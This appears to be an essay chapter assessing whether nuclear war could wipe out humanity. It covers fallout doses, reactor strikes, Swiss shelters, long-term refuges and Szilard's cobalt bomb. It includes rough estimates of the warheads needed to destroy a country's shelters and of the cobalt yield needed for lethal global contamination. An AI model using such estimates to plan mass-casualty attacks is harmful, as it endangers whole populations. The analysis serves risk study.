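Fallout could cause extinction only if global fallout, the kind that can reach everyone, were lethal. Distance and time weaken it greatly. In the weeks after Bravo's test series ended in May 1954, a Japanese survey ship found surface seawater with more than 1,000 radioactive decays a minute per litre as far as 2,000 kilometres from Bikini, according to *Long-range transport of radiocaesium derived from global fallout and the Fukushima accident*. By the summer of 1955, the radioactivity had spread through much of the western North Pacific, but it measured no more than about 30 decays a minute per litre.

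Air measurements after France's later tests in the Pacific show a similar drop. *Radiological Impact of Atmospheric Nuclear Weapons Tests at Mururoa and Fangataufa Atolls* reports that in most years the air over Tahiti, more than 1,000 kilometres from the explosions, contained 100 to 1,100 times as much radioactivity from the tests as the air over New Zealand.

The atmospheric tests also allow a rough estimate of the radiation dose from a full war. The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) counted 543 tests in its 2000 report, with a total yield of 440 megatons, 189 of them from fission. The average person's yearly dose from the tests peaked at about 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, and the total so far is about 1 millisievert. Natural radiation gives people about 2.4 millisieverts every year. Carbon-14 from the tests will add about 2.5 millisieverts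 more, spread over thousands of years.

If half the yield of today's usable warheads comes from fission, a war that used them all would release about 1,000 megatons of fission energy, a little over five times as much as the tests did. Multiplying the doses from the tests by the same factor gives an average dose of 5 to 6 millisieverts, equal to just over two years of natural radiation.

That is almost certainly too low. Most of the tests' yield came from multi-megaton bombs, which put their debris high in the stratosphere, where it decayed for a year or more before falling. Today's smaller warheads would leave more of their debris lower in the atmosphere, so it would fall sooner, while it was more radioactive. The tests were also spread over decades in remote places, and much of their heaviest fallout landed on ocean or desert, whereas in a war it would land on the countries under attack.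 Smoke from burning cities might also change how the upper atmosphere circulates, though nobody knows by how much.

SCOPE 28 modelled a war directly and got higher doses. For its 6,000-megaton war, it estimated an average dose of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 gray from global fallout over fifty years in the northern hemisphere, and about a twentieth of that in the southern. Scaled down to today's arsenals, these doses would be about 0.03 to 0.07 gray in the north and 0.002 to 0.003 in the south. The northern figure is around ten times the estimate based on the tests, partly because SCOPE 28 assumed that people spent all fifty years outdoors and that rain washed no fallout away.

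Even on these higher figures, global fallout would expose most people to less radiation over fifty years than natural sources do. But if everyone in the northern hemisphere survived the war, an average dose of 0.05 sieverts would still cause nearly 20 million cancer deaths there, assuming that each sievert raises a person's risk of fatal cancer by 5 percentage points.

Even with the Cold War arsenals, fallout in the southern hemisphere would have been far too weak to kill a population. The total yield of the American stockpile peaked in 1960 at about 20,000 megatons. Scaling SCOPE 28's estimates up to that yield gives an average dose over fifty years of about 0.3 to 0.7 gray in the northern hemisphere and no more than about 0.03 gray in the southern. Some northern regions would have received several times the average.

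### Strikes on reactors and spent fuel

Nuclear power stations contain much more long-lived radioactive material than bombs produce. The most important is caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years, evaporates easily and gets into food. The atmospheric tests spread about 300 kilograms of it around the world, and the 1986 Chernobyl accident released about 27 kilograms. Today's warheads would produce around 2 tonnes. By a rough estimate, the world's 440 or so power reactors contain 30 tonnes, and stored spent fuel contains about 200.

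A warhead that exploded on a power station could break it open and carry some of this material up in its cloud. The bomb's fission products would give off most of the radiation for the first few hours. The reactor fuel would then contribute a growing share, because most of its fastest-decaying substances would have decayed before the attack. The rule that dose rates fall tenfold with each sevenfold increase in time would no longer hold, so leaving shelter after a few weeks might not be safe. A reactor could also melt down without a direct hit if its cooling pumps lost power for long enough, as happened at Fukushima in 2011.

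Caesium from Chernobyl fell on hill farms in Wales, more than 2,000 kilometres away, and Britain restricted the sale of some Welsh sheep until 2012. Ladish is therefore wrong that a nuclear explosion would spread the fuel several hundred kilometres at most. His claim that the dangerous contamination would cover a limited area is better supported, since the radiation in Wales caused problems for farmers but put nobody's life in immediate danger.

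A rough upper limit is an attack that turns all the fuel in every reactor and store into fine dust and spreads it around the world as evenly as the nuclear tests spread their fallout. This would release about 230 tonnes of caesium-137, nearly 800 times as much as the tests did. The caesium from the tests gave the average person a little under half a millisievert, so this attack would give about a third of a sievert, mostly over several decades. Even with the added dose from other substances in the fuel, the attack would cause cancer on a huge scale but would not end a population.

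No attacker could do anything close to this. Much of the spent fuel sits in thick steel and concrete casks, spread over hundreds of sites, and a warhead would vaporise only the fuel nearest to it. But strikes on power stations could ruin farmland for decades in some of the most densely populated parts of the world. Hungry survivors there would have to choose between eating contaminated food and moving.

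### Deaths from fallout and from blast

Fallout would probably also kill fewer people than the explosions. The atmospheric scientist Owen Toon estimates that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout radiation, which implies that fallout might kill tens of millions. His estimate appears in *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), an announcement by CISAC, a Stanford research centre, of a talk he is due to give on 13 October. The announcement doesn't include a calculation, but the ratio is plausible for a war in which most warheads explode in the air over cities.

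It would not hold for an attack on missile silos in thinly populated country, where the explosions would kill relatively few people and ground bursts would send heavy fallout downwind. In 2023, Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University modelled such an attack on the American silos and found that fallout could kill from a few hundred thousand to more than four million people, depending on the winds that day.

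## Switzerland's shelters and what bunkers can do

Most people who would otherwise die from fallout could survive by spending about two weeks underground. Switzerland has more shelter places than residents, and a typical place would probably cut the radiation dose by a factor of several hundred. But the government plans for stays of hours or days and advises households to store a week's food. If the danger lasted years, people would have to come out long before it ended.

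### How earth and concrete reduce the dose

Gamma rays from fallout lose energy mainly by colliding with electrons. A kilogram of earth contains about as many electrons as a kilogram of concrete, so protection depends on the mass between a person and the fallout. About 145 kilograms per square metre halves the dose, which works out at 6 centimetres of concrete or 9 centimetres of packed earth. Each further layer of the same thickness halves what remains:

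P = 2^(x/h)

Here x is the thickness of the material and h is the thickness that halves the dose. The protection factor, P, is the dose outdoors divided by the dose inside. Ten halvings give a factor of 1,024, so a factor of about 1,000 requires 60 centimetres of concrete or 90 centimetres of earth.

Small errors in h make a big difference. Some published values are a third higher, at about 8 centimetres for concrete, which would reduce the factor for 60 centimetres to 180. But much of the radiation reaches an underground room at a slant and crosses more earth than the formula allows for. Glasstone and Dolan's handbook gives a factor of 5,000 for a space three feet (91 centimetres) underground.

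A wooden house has a factor of only about 2 or 3 in the same handbook, and most of that protection comes from keeping people a few metres away from the fallout. A cellar has a factor of 10 to 20, because the soil around it blocks nearly all the radiation from the ground outside. During the Cold War, American officials accepted a building as a public fallout shelter if its factor was at least 40.

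The table applies these factors to the first two weeks of fallout in the Castle Bravo section's worked example.

| Where someone spends the two weeks | Protection factor | Dose (roentgens) | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 1 | 3,400 | Death |
| Wooden house | 2–3 | 1,100–1,700 | Death |
| Cellar | 10–20 | 170–340 | Sickness, but most survive |
| Basic fallout shelter | 40 | 85 | Little or no illness |
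| Purpose-built shelter | 1,000 | 3.4 | No illness |

The protection factor only helps people once they are inside. In this example, someone who spent the first half-hour walking to a shelter with a factor of 1,000 would receive more than twice as much radiation as someone who went straight down to a cellar with a factor of 20.

### The Swiss programme

According to Swissinfo, a federal law of 4 October 1963 required the owner of every new home in Switzerland to include a shelter or pay towards a public one. The current law, the *Bundesgesetz über den Bevölkerungsschutz und den Zivilschutz* (2019), keeps the duty to build or pay. According to *Shelters for the population*, from the Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS in German), owners have to build where their municipality has too few places, and otherwise pay 1,400 Swiss francs for each place they don't build.

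In 2022 Switzerland had about 370,000 shelters, with 9.3 million places for 8.7 million residents, according to BABS's *Konzept Schutzbauten* (2023). That was enough for 107 per cent of the population, though five cantons had fewer places than people. The figure was 114 per cent in 2006, Swissinfo reports, so the population has grown faster than the number of places.

A shelter has to withstand an overpressure of about 1 bar, or ten tonnes per square metre, which is nearly three times the pressure that flattens most houses. A 300-kiloton airburst would produce that pressure out to roughly 2.5 kilometres, so blast might overwhelm shelters over about 20 square kilometres, less than a third of the area where houses would collapse. By 1984 builders had put up more than 150,000 shelters. The preface to *Technische Weisungen für den Pflichtschutzraumbau* (1984), the civil defence office's building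 manual, describes the rules they followed as the first in the world to take full account of nuclear weapons.

The rooms are cramped. Each person gets at least 1 square metre of floor and 2.5 cubic metres of space, according to BABS's *Der Schutzraum*, a brochure for householders, and thirty people share a dry toilet. A fan powered by electricity or a hand crank draws in air through a valve that protects against blast. If the air outside is contaminated, the occupants can pass it through a filter. The fan keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so that air leaks out through any gaps instead of in.

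People could not go long without the fan. A resting adult breathes out about 20 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. In 2.5 cubic metres of still air, the gas would reach 3 per cent after about four hours, enough to cause headaches and heavy breathing. After about twelve hours it would reach 10 per cent, which makes people lose consciousness.

Switzerland's current shelter strategy, BABS's *Dachstrategie Schutzbauten* (2025), says people could stay inside continuously for days or even weeks, but it expects short stays. It focuses mainly on conventional attacks, like those on Ukraine, although it no longer rules out nuclear ones.

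### Ageing equipment and the 2026 rules

Most of the shelters are 30 to 40 years old. The concrete should last 80 to 100 years, but most of the technical parts, including fans, filters and rubber seals, last about 40. Inspectors cannot tell by looking at a sealed gas filter whether it still works. Switzerland's defence ministry, the VBS, acknowledges in *Änderung der Zivilschutzverordnung (Schutzbauten)* (2025) that BABS has no reliable figures on the age and condition of the shelters. The coverage rate therefore overstates how many people could move into fully working shelters tomorrow.

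The government approved new shelter rules on 22 October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to BABS's *Umsetzung Konzept Schutzbauten* (2025). When an inspection finds that a shelter is at least 40 years old, the owner has five years to replace its worn-out parts. Inspections can be ten years apart, so the whole renewal could take fifteen years. Public shelters that lack bunks and toilets must now get them.

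Owners will get most of the cost back, according to the city of Winterthur's *Werterhalt von Schutzbauten* (2026). The money comes from fees that builders have paid, which stood at about 880 million francs at the end of 2022. That is only about 95 francs per existing shelter place, and some of those the VBS consulted doubted it would be enough. The government also approved extra money towards a 220-million-franc programme for about 200 command posts and civil defence bases, but this does not cover residents' shelters.

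The smallest shelters are the hardest to justify renewing. Swissinfo reports that about 100,000 shelters have fewer than seven places, and manufacturers no longer make the hand-cranked fans they use. BABS says it has no plans to abolish them altogether but prefers to move people to larger shelters.

An ageing shelter can still protect people from fallout because its concrete stops the gamma rays. Even with a worn-out filter, it would give nearly all of its original protection as long as the people inside had enough air.

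Finland has a similar programme with fewer, larger shelters, which hold an average of 95 people each, compared with 25 in Switzerland. In 2023 Finland's interior ministry counted about 50,500 shelters, with room for 4.8 million of the country's 5.6 million people. Finnish law requires shelters in larger buildings, and owners must be able to get them ready within 72 hours.

### Living in a shelter for two weeks

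Swiss owners have five days to prepare a shelter, and many use theirs as a cellar or hobby room. That timetable suits a slowly worsening crisis, but a missile from Russia would arrive in half an hour or less. BABS allows for a walk of about that long between home and shelter. People with a shelter in their own building could still take cover behind its concrete, even if the room was full of stored belongings.

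They would probably run short of water first. The Swiss authorities recommend storing a week's food and 9 litres of water per person, enough water for three days at 3 litres a day. Fetching more from upstairs would be fairly safe after the first two days, if the building was still standing and the taps still worked. In the example above, the outdoor dose rate would be about 9 roentgens an hour by then, so ten minutes in a kitchen with a protection factor of 3 would add only half a roentgen.

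Heat could drive people out sooner. Each person gives off about 100 watts, so fifty people in a small concrete room warm it as much as five one-kilowatt heaters. Ventilation carries some of the heat away, but it might not be enough in a hot summer or if the fan is hand-cranked.

Fire is a worse danger in cities. When British bombers set off a firestorm in Hamburg in July 1943, many of the tens of thousands of victims died in cellars and shelters that the bombs had not broken open. Most of them probably died from carbon monoxide and heat, although people often say that the fire used up the oxygen. Charcoal gas filters do not stop carbon monoxide. Occupants of a shelter could shut the air intake, but the carbon dioxide they breathed out would force them to reopen it within hours, while the rubble overhead might stay hot for days. BABS tells owners to clear anything that can burn from the rooms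 next to and above the shelter, which would help in a single house fire but much less if the whole district burned. BABS also warns in the brochure that the shelters offer hardly enough protection against a direct hit, even by a conventional weapon.

After two weeks, the people in the worked example could come out for a few hours a day and sleep in the shelter. Two hours outdoors would add about 2 roentgens at first, and less each day. They would need somebody to bring food, or land to grow it on. If an attacker had added cobalt to the bombs, the radiation would fade over years instead of weeks, and two weeks indoors would help little.

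### Refuges meant to last for years

A refuge would need to keep a group alive through the whole catastrophe and leave them able to rebuild a population. Storing enough food is the easy part. An adult needs about 225 kilograms of grain a year for energy, plus some fats, protein and vitamins. A hundred people would need about 110 tonnes of grain for five years, which would fill about 150 cubic metres, roughly the volume of a small flat. Water would have to come from a well or a spring, because drinking water alone would take up more than three times as much space as the grain. The group would also need seeds, tools and medicine. It would have to include children or adults young enough to have them, and people who knew how to farm without fuel or fertiliser.

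The economist Robin Hanson argued for refuges in "Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction" (2008). He worried that survivors of the initial disaster might still die out because they depended on an economy that no longer existed. He thought a refuge for around a hundred people might be enough to prevent extinction, though that number is at the low end of estimates for a population that could recover. A group that small could not run modern industry, so Hanson suggested filling the refuge with hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers and rotating them to keep their skills fresh.

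The philosopher Nick Beckstead was more doubtful in "How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?" (2015). A refuge prevents extinction only if its occupants survive, everybody else dies or fails to recover, and the occupants then rebuild. Other survivors could rebuild after a milder disaster, and a much worse one would destroy the refuge's chances too. Beckstead noted that the world already has government bunkers, submarine crews and isolated peoples, and tentatively concluded that purpose-built refuges would add little in most of the disasters he considered.

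His argument looks strong in the case of nuclear war. Blast and local fallout would miss whole continents, and remote islands with working farms already do much of what a refuge is supposed to do, with far more people. A refuge would be more valuable against something that reached every community outside it, such as an engineered pandemic. Still, a refuge would be fairly cheap, and nobody can be certain how the survivors of a nuclear war would cope. For someone who cares about extinction as much as Parfit did, a small chance of preventing it could justify the cost.

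Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green proposed using nuclear submarines in "Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe" (2017). A submarine is hard to find, the sea shields it from fallout, and its reactor can run for years. Food limits the length of ordinary patrols, partly because navies use space for missiles that could store food. A Trident missile takes up about 47 cubic metres, which could instead hold some 35 tonnes of grain, enough to feed a hundred people for a year and a half.

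A submarine on ordinary patrol would make a poor refuge, though. Its crew is mostly men, it carries no seeds or farm tools, and enemy forces would be hunting it. Turchin and Green's proposal makes more sense for retired, disarmed submarines with crews chosen for the purpose. Even then, the crew would have to find land they could farm before the food ran out or the machinery failed.

### Whether an attacker could destroy the bunkers

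An attacker who wanted to kill everyone could aim at the shelters. Switzerland alone has 38 shelters for every usable warhead in the world, but most of the shelters are close together, so one warhead could crush hundreds or thousands of them.

Area gives a better estimate of how many warheads an attack on the shelters would take. A 300-kiloton airburst would exceed the Swiss design pressure over about 20 square kilometres, and Switzerland has roughly 3,300 square kilometres of built-up land. About 165 warheads would cover that land if their blast areas fitted together perfectly. The real number would be several times higher, because Swiss towns and villages are spread along valleys and many of the blasts would fall partly on empty mountainside. Covering the entire country, which has about 0.1 per cent of the world's population, would take about 2,000 warheads, just over a fifth of those usable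 today.

So an attacker could destroy most of one small country's shelters, but not those of the whole world, let alone every mine, cave, metro tunnel and ordinary cellar. The attacker could hold some warheads back and contaminate the same places every few weeks, which would keep people indoors until their food ran out. But that would leave fewer warheads for each attack, so less land would be contaminated at any one time.

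Purpose-built refuges would be easier targets because there would be few of them. If the world had ten, an attacker who knew where they all were could fire hundreds of warheads at each. Their survival would then depend heavily on depth. The US National Research Council estimated in *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) that a 300-kiloton warhead exploding a few metres underground could destroy a bunker about 200 metres down, and a 1-megaton warhead one about 300 metres down. Repeated strikes on the same crater might reach somewhat deeper. The American command centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado has up to about 600 metres of granite above it, and South Africa's deepest gold mines go down nearly 4 kilometres.

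Rock warms by about 25 degrees for each kilometre of depth. It warms more slowly in the South African goldfields, but miners at the deepest levels there still depend on refrigerated air. A bunker half a kilometre down would escape most ground shock without becoming unbearably hot. Its entrances and air shafts would still have to reach the surface, where explosions could bury them under rubble. The people inside would need several exits, tools for digging themselves out, and a way to clean their own air until they got out.

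## Szilard's cobalt bomb and the sums behind it

Ordinary fallout weakens so quickly that two weeks in a good shelter would save most people from it. In February 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard warned that hydrogen bombs could produce fallout that stayed dangerous for years, and that enough of it would kill everyone on Earth. This weapon became known as the cobalt bomb. The physics is sound, but the explosion would need about twice the yield of all today's usable warheads even if nothing went to waste, and about twenty times as much on Szilard's own figures. Even then, some people would probably survive.

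### The broadcast of 26 February 1950

President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. Less than four weeks later, four scientists discussed the decision on the University of Chicago Round Table, an unscripted weekly programme on NBC radio. One was Szilard, who had helped persuade the American government in 1939 to start work on the atomic bomb. The others were the chemist Harrison Brown, the physicist Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war.

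According to the transcript, *The Facts About the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950), Szilard wanted the discussion because Truman had said the country would make hydrogen bombs but had not explained what they were. Newspapers had printed a mixture of true and false statements about them.

Bethe brought up carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that neutrons from the explosions would make in the air. It lasts for thousands of years, and he thought enough bombs might make life impossible. Szilard replied that this would take a very large number of bombs, and described a different danger. Most elements become radioactive when they absorb neutrons, so someone could deliberately surround a bomb with an element that would turn into a dangerous one. He assumed that the product would last for five years, go up into the air and gradually settle as dust over the whole Earth. He had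 calculated that 50 tons of neutrons would be "plenty to kill everybody", and that producing them would take about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen.

Szilard did not name cobalt in this passage, but a lifetime of five years fits cobalt-60. Brown compared the dust to the ash from Krakatoa's 1883 eruption, which circled the Earth for months. The two men agreed that killing everyone on Earth by radioactivity would take more bombs than killing everyone in one country, but would not require directing the dust to a particular place. To kill everyone in one country, the attacker would have to get the dust there, and nobody knew whether the winds would carry it.

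Szilard asked who would want to kill everybody, and answered that a country might threaten to. If the United States were about to win a ten-year war against the Soviet Union, for example, the Soviet leaders could threaten to set off their bombs and kill everyone if American forces came any farther. Szilard did not know whether either country would carry out such a threat, but he doubted that the other would risk ignoring it, so either could make itself invincible. He was not proposing that anyone build the weapon.

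Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported the claim, along with Brown's warning that radioactivity released over the Pacific could drift across the whole United States. In Engineering and Science Monthly's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), the physicist Robert Bacher complained that some alarming statements about hydrogen bombs described things that were physically possible but too improbable to deserve serious attention for the moment. That fairly describes Szilard's scenario in 1950, when nobody had yet built a hydrogen bomb.

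### Arnold's check

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reprinted the discussion by Bethe and colleagues in April. In October, James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago who was helping to develop radiocarbon dating, published his own calculation. The Harvard Crimson's *Science Column* (1950) summarised the dispute from that week's New York Times. Arnold estimated that a big enough hydrogen-cobalt bomb would cost $40 billion, and thought it would leave some areas relatively uncontaminated and some people alive.

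The cost was about twenty times that of the wartime atomic bomb project, or more than an eighth of what the American economy produced in 1950. A superpower willing to spread the work over a decade could still have afforded it. In the broadcast, Szilard had guessed that the arms race would cost the United States $40 billion a year, including $15 billion to move people out of the coastal cities. Arnold's doubts about how evenly the cobalt would spread were a stronger objection than the cost, because the claim was that everyone would die and uneven fallout could leave survivors.

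The Harvard Crimson was appalled that a newspaper had put the question in its science column. It complained that the two men were arguing over when someone could wipe out humanity, while nobody asked whether people would have the sense to prevent it.

### How cobalt becomes radioactive

All natural cobalt is cobalt-59, a stable isotope with 27 protons and 32 neutrons. If its nucleus captures another neutron, it becomes cobalt-60, which is radioactive. Cobalt-60 decays into stable nickel-60, giving off an electron and two gamma rays. The gamma rays together carry about 2.5 million electronvolts and can pass through a person or a brick wall. Hospitals have long used them to treat cancer.

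Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.27 years, so it would lose less than a quarter of its radioactivity in two years. Dust in the stratosphere can take a year or more to come down, and a substance with a half-life of days would have almost all decayed by then. A substance that lasts much longer decays too slowly to give a high dose. Carbon-14 has a half-life about a thousand times as long as that of cobalt-60, so an equal number of atoms would produce about a thousandth as many decays each year. Each decay is also much less harmful from outside the body, because carbon-14 emits no gamma rays. Szilard could therefore agree with Bethe about carbon-14 and still regard it as the lesser danger.

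### One gram per square kilometre

Suppose that somebody spread one gram of cobalt-60 evenly over each square kilometre of the planet, sea included. The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres, so the total would be

510 million km² × 1 g/km² = 510 million g = 510 tonnes

The becquerel is the unit of radioactivity, equal to one decay per second. A gram of cobalt-60 contains about 1.0 × 10²² atoms. The fraction that decays each second is 0.693 divided by the half-life in seconds, which is 1.66 × 10⁸. The activity of one gram is therefore

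1.0 × 10²² × 0.693 / (1.66 × 10⁸) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹³ becquerels

A square kilometre is a million square metres, so each square metre would have about 42 million becquerels.

Some web pages put the activity of a gram of cobalt-60 at about 1.85 trillion becquerels (50 curies), less than a twentieth of the true value. The mistake may come from commercial radiation sources, in which only a few per cent of the cobalt atoms are cobalt-60. Anyone who used the lower figure would overestimate the size of the bomb required by a factor of more than twenty.

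The last step converts becquerels on the ground into a dose. Standard dose tables imply that a person standing all year on open ground with a million becquerels of cobalt-60 per square metre would receive about 0.074 sieverts. At 42 million becquerels per square metre, the dose would be 3.1 sieverts a year at the initial rate, or 2.9 in the first year after allowing for decay. The total would be about 12 sieverts over the first half-life, 6 over the second and 24 over all time. The cobalt on one square metre would give off about 530 joules of gamma rays in a year, which is certainly enough energy for such a dose, since 3 gray is only 3 joules per kilogram of body.

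It is less obvious that this would kill everyone. Spread over a year, 3 sieverts is about 8 thousandths of a sievert a day, which is far less deadly than the same dose within a few days. An accident in Mexico City in 1962 shows how much the rate matters. A boy took home a lost capsule of cobalt-60, which stayed in the house for about four months. The boy, his mother, his sister and his grandmother died. His father, who was often out at work, survived a dose estimated at around 10 gray.

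Most people who lived outdoors would therefore probably survive the first year, but a large share of them would eventually develop fatal cancers. The usual rule of 5 per cent extra risk per sievert gives 60 per cent for 12 sieverts, although the rule is unreliable at doses that high.

Infertility would be a more direct route to extinction. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose standards most countries follow, puts the threshold for permanent sterility from exposure lasting many years at about 2 gray a year for men and a little above 0.2 gray a year for women. At one gram per square kilometre, people who were always outdoors would receive doses above both thresholds, so a population that took no precautions might die out because it stopped having children.

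Cobalt bomb fallout would have to contain far more cobalt-60 to kill people as quickly as it does in Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*. Giving people a sievert a day would take more than 100 grams per square kilometre.

### How large an explosion it would take

Each cobalt-60 nucleus contains one captured neutron, which makes up about 1/59 of its mass, so the 510 tonnes of cobalt-60 would require about 8.6 tonnes of neutrons. When heavy hydrogen fuses completely, it releases about a sixth of its mass as free neutrons and yields about 82 megatons per tonne. Producing 8.6 tonnes of neutrons would therefore take about 51 tonnes of heavy hydrogen and release about 4,200 megatons. The exact yield depends on which fusion reactions take place, but it would be on the order of 4,000 megatons if the cobalt captured every neutron.

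No real explosion would come close to that. Many neutrons would escape or end up in other materials, and many cobalt nuclei would capture none. It would therefore take much more than 510 tonnes of ordinary cobalt.

Szilard's 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would release about 41,000 megatons if all of it fused. This is nearly ten times as much as in the calculation above, because he wanted 50 tons of neutrons instead of 8.6 and assumed that only a tenth of the fuel's mass would become useful neutrons, instead of a sixth. If cobalt captured all 50 tons, it would form nearly 3,000 tonnes of cobalt-60, or almost 6 grams per square kilometre. The average dose to someone always outdoors would be about 17 sieverts in the first year. Few people could live outdoors for several years at that level, so Szilard had allowed a sensible margin.

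The physicist W. H. Clark reached a figure similar to Szilard's in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1961. According to Time, he estimated that about 50,000 megatons of cobalt bombs could in theory produce enough lasting radioactivity to kill everyone. Both men had to assume so much that the small difference between their figures is not meaningful.

A much lower estimate, of at least 960 megatons, circulates on internet forums, but its author did not show the working. On the assumptions used here, 960 megatons would produce less than a quarter of a gram per square kilometre and a first-year dose of about 0.7 sieverts. The estimate may be lower because it counted only the cobalt needed to cover the land, which would cut 4,200 megatons to about 1,200. However, dust from a global cloud would also fall on the sea.

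| Estimate | Yield (megatons) | Compared with today's usable warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Internet forum | At least 960 | 0.5 times |
| One gram per square kilometre, no neutrons lost | 4,200 | 2 times |
| Szilard, 1950 | 41,000 | 20 times |
| Clark, 1961 | 50,000 | 25 times |

Adding cobalt to the existing arsenals would not produce enough cobalt-60. If about half of today's 2,000 megatons comes from fusion, its neutrons could make at most a quarter of a gram of cobalt-60 per square kilometre. The actual amount would be far smaller, because existing warheads already use many of those neutrons to increase their yield. The American stockpile's total yield peaked in 1960 at only half of what Szilard's figures imply.

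### Cobalt and ordinary fallout over time

Cobalt fallout would start much weaker than the local fallout from an ordinary bomb. The next table compares one gram of cobalt-60 per square kilometre with the Castle Bravo section's example of heavy local fallout, which had a dose rate of 1,000 roentgens an hour one hour after the explosion. It assumes the cobalt is already on the ground. The last two figures for ordinary fallout are upper limits, because the usual formula overestimates it after six months.

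| Time since the explosion | Ordinary local fallout (roentgens an hour) | Cobalt-60 at 1 g/km² (roentgens an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 0.04 |
| 14 days | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 14 weeks | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 6 months | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 1 year | Below 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 5 years | Below 0.003 | 0.02 |

The ordinary fallout would kill someone outdoors within hours, but by about the seventh month the cobalt would be giving off more radiation. That date would depend on how much of each fell locally.

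According to Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, ordinary fallout would also leave "hot spots", and lingering radiation could threaten survivors for one to five years. People could move away from the hot spots, but if cobalt covered the whole planet, they would have no clean country to move to.

The slow start would also give people time to gather food and prepare a shelter. Someone who spent a week outdoors doing this in the cobalt example would receive about 0.06 sieverts, which would not make them ill. But people might see no reason to prepare, because nobody would be getting sick.

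### Who would survive

The calculation assumes an even layer, and no explosion has ever produced one. Rain and snow bring down most global fallout, so deserts receive less than wet regions. About three-quarters of the strontium-90 from atmospheric bomb tests fell in the northern hemisphere. In the one-gram case, a region that received a tenth of the average would have an outdoor dose of about 0.3 sieverts in the first year. To bring the least contaminated inhabited regions up to the intended dose, an attacker would have to increase the total in proportion to their shortfall, which might mean several times the yield or more than ten times.

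A very large explosion might spread its cobalt even less evenly. If it happened near the ground, much of the cobalt would come down close by, as Bravo's fission products did. If it broke out through the top of the atmosphere, as Reines and Suydam's calculation suggests, some of the cobalt might rise very high and take years to come down, becoming less radioactive in the meantime.

About 71 per cent of an even layer of cobalt would fall on the sea, where waves and currents would mix it downwards. Water blocks gamma rays well. In the one-gram case, once the cobalt had mixed through the top hundred metres, the crew of a ship with clean decks would receive roughly 3 thousandths of a sievert a year from the water below, about a thousandth of the dose on open ground. Fish and especially shellfish would take up some of the cobalt, so a seafood diet could add far more than that, but people on boats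 would still have a much better chance of surviving than people on open ground.

On land, the dose would fall faster than the cobalt decays. Rain would wash cobalt off roofs and roads and carry some of it into the soil, which would block more of the radiation the deeper the cobalt sank. People could speed this up by washing buildings and scraping off topsoil. Much of the dose at any spot comes from the ground within a few tens of metres, so cleaning up a village would help the people there even if the hills beyond stayed contaminated. Ploughing would bury much of the cobalt in farmland. After the Fukushima accident, Japanese workers removed soil from around houses, schools and fields over a wide area, and dose rates typically fell by half or somewhat more. Survivors of a cobalt bomb would have fewer machines for this work but a greater need to do it.

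Shelter would reduce the dose much more. In the one-gram case, someone who spent two hours a day outdoors and the rest in a cellar with a protection factor of 15 would receive about 0.45 sieverts in the first year. At the level Szilard's figures imply, they would receive about 2.6 sieverts. Moving to a purpose-built shelter and spending only half an hour a day outdoors would cut that to about 0.4. These figures are slightly too low, because gamma rays from cobalt-60 are more penetrating than most of those from ordinary fallout.

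Keeping this up for long enough is harder than surviving the first year. Without weathering or clean-up, the outdoor dose in the one-gram case would take about 26 years to fall to a tenth of a sievert a year, a level at which people do not develop radiation sickness. At Szilard's level it would take about 40 years. If weathering and clean-up cut the dose to a quarter, the wait would be two half-lives shorter, or about ten and a half years. A hundred people living entirely on stored grain for 26 years would need nearly 600 tonnes, and grain seldom keeps that long. Nearly all shelters, including Switzerland's, hold supplies for a tiny fraction of that time.

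But people would not have to stay underground for the whole period. They could farm in short shifts, leave most outdoor work to people past childbearing age, and keep children and young adults inside. Some communities would fail at this, but extinction would require all of them to fail, including those in the least contaminated regions and any with mines or caves near farmland.

Clark also expected the human race to survive the hydrogen bomb, "though it will be a close thing". Time reported his view that enough people might find refuge in deep caves or shelters to wait out the radioactivity and start again. He concluded that exterminating humanity would take a major effort by one or both of the great powers. His conclusion is reasonable for an attack of 50,000 megatons, but may not hold for a larger one, and no law of physics limits the size. Ten times as much cobalt would add about seventeen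 and a half years to the wait and make farming in short shifts far more dangerous.

### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

A bomb meant to kill everyone could be set off in its owner's territory, as in Wellerstein's story about the bomb that Teller planned to deliver to his own backyard. Szilard worried in the broadcast that hydrogen bombs might be too heavy to deliver, but weight hardly matters for a bomb that stays where it is built, which could be as large as a ship or a factory. Missile defences would be useless against it, so an enemy would have to find it and disable it without setting it off.

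Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, made the idea famous in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a Doomsday Machine whose only function was to destroy all human life, and supposed for the sake of argument that it might cost $10 billion. Its owners would bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer and sensors all over the United States. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, the computer would set off the machine. Kahn said little about how such a machine would work, and Clark tried to supply the missing numbers in the Bulletin article.

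In *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn used the Doomsday Machine to test the belief that the most frightening deterrent is the best one, not to recommend building it. He listed other qualities a deterrent should have, including being persuasive, cheap, safe from accidents and controllable. The machine would be frightening, and its automatic trigger would make the threat persuasive, because nobody could hope that the American president would lose his nerve. But the trigger would also remove all control, so if deterrence failed once, through a mistake or a faulty sensor, everyone would die, including the people the machine was meant to protect. Kahn thought almost everyone who considered the idea rejected it, except a few scientists and engineers who cared only about making deterrence as strong as possible.

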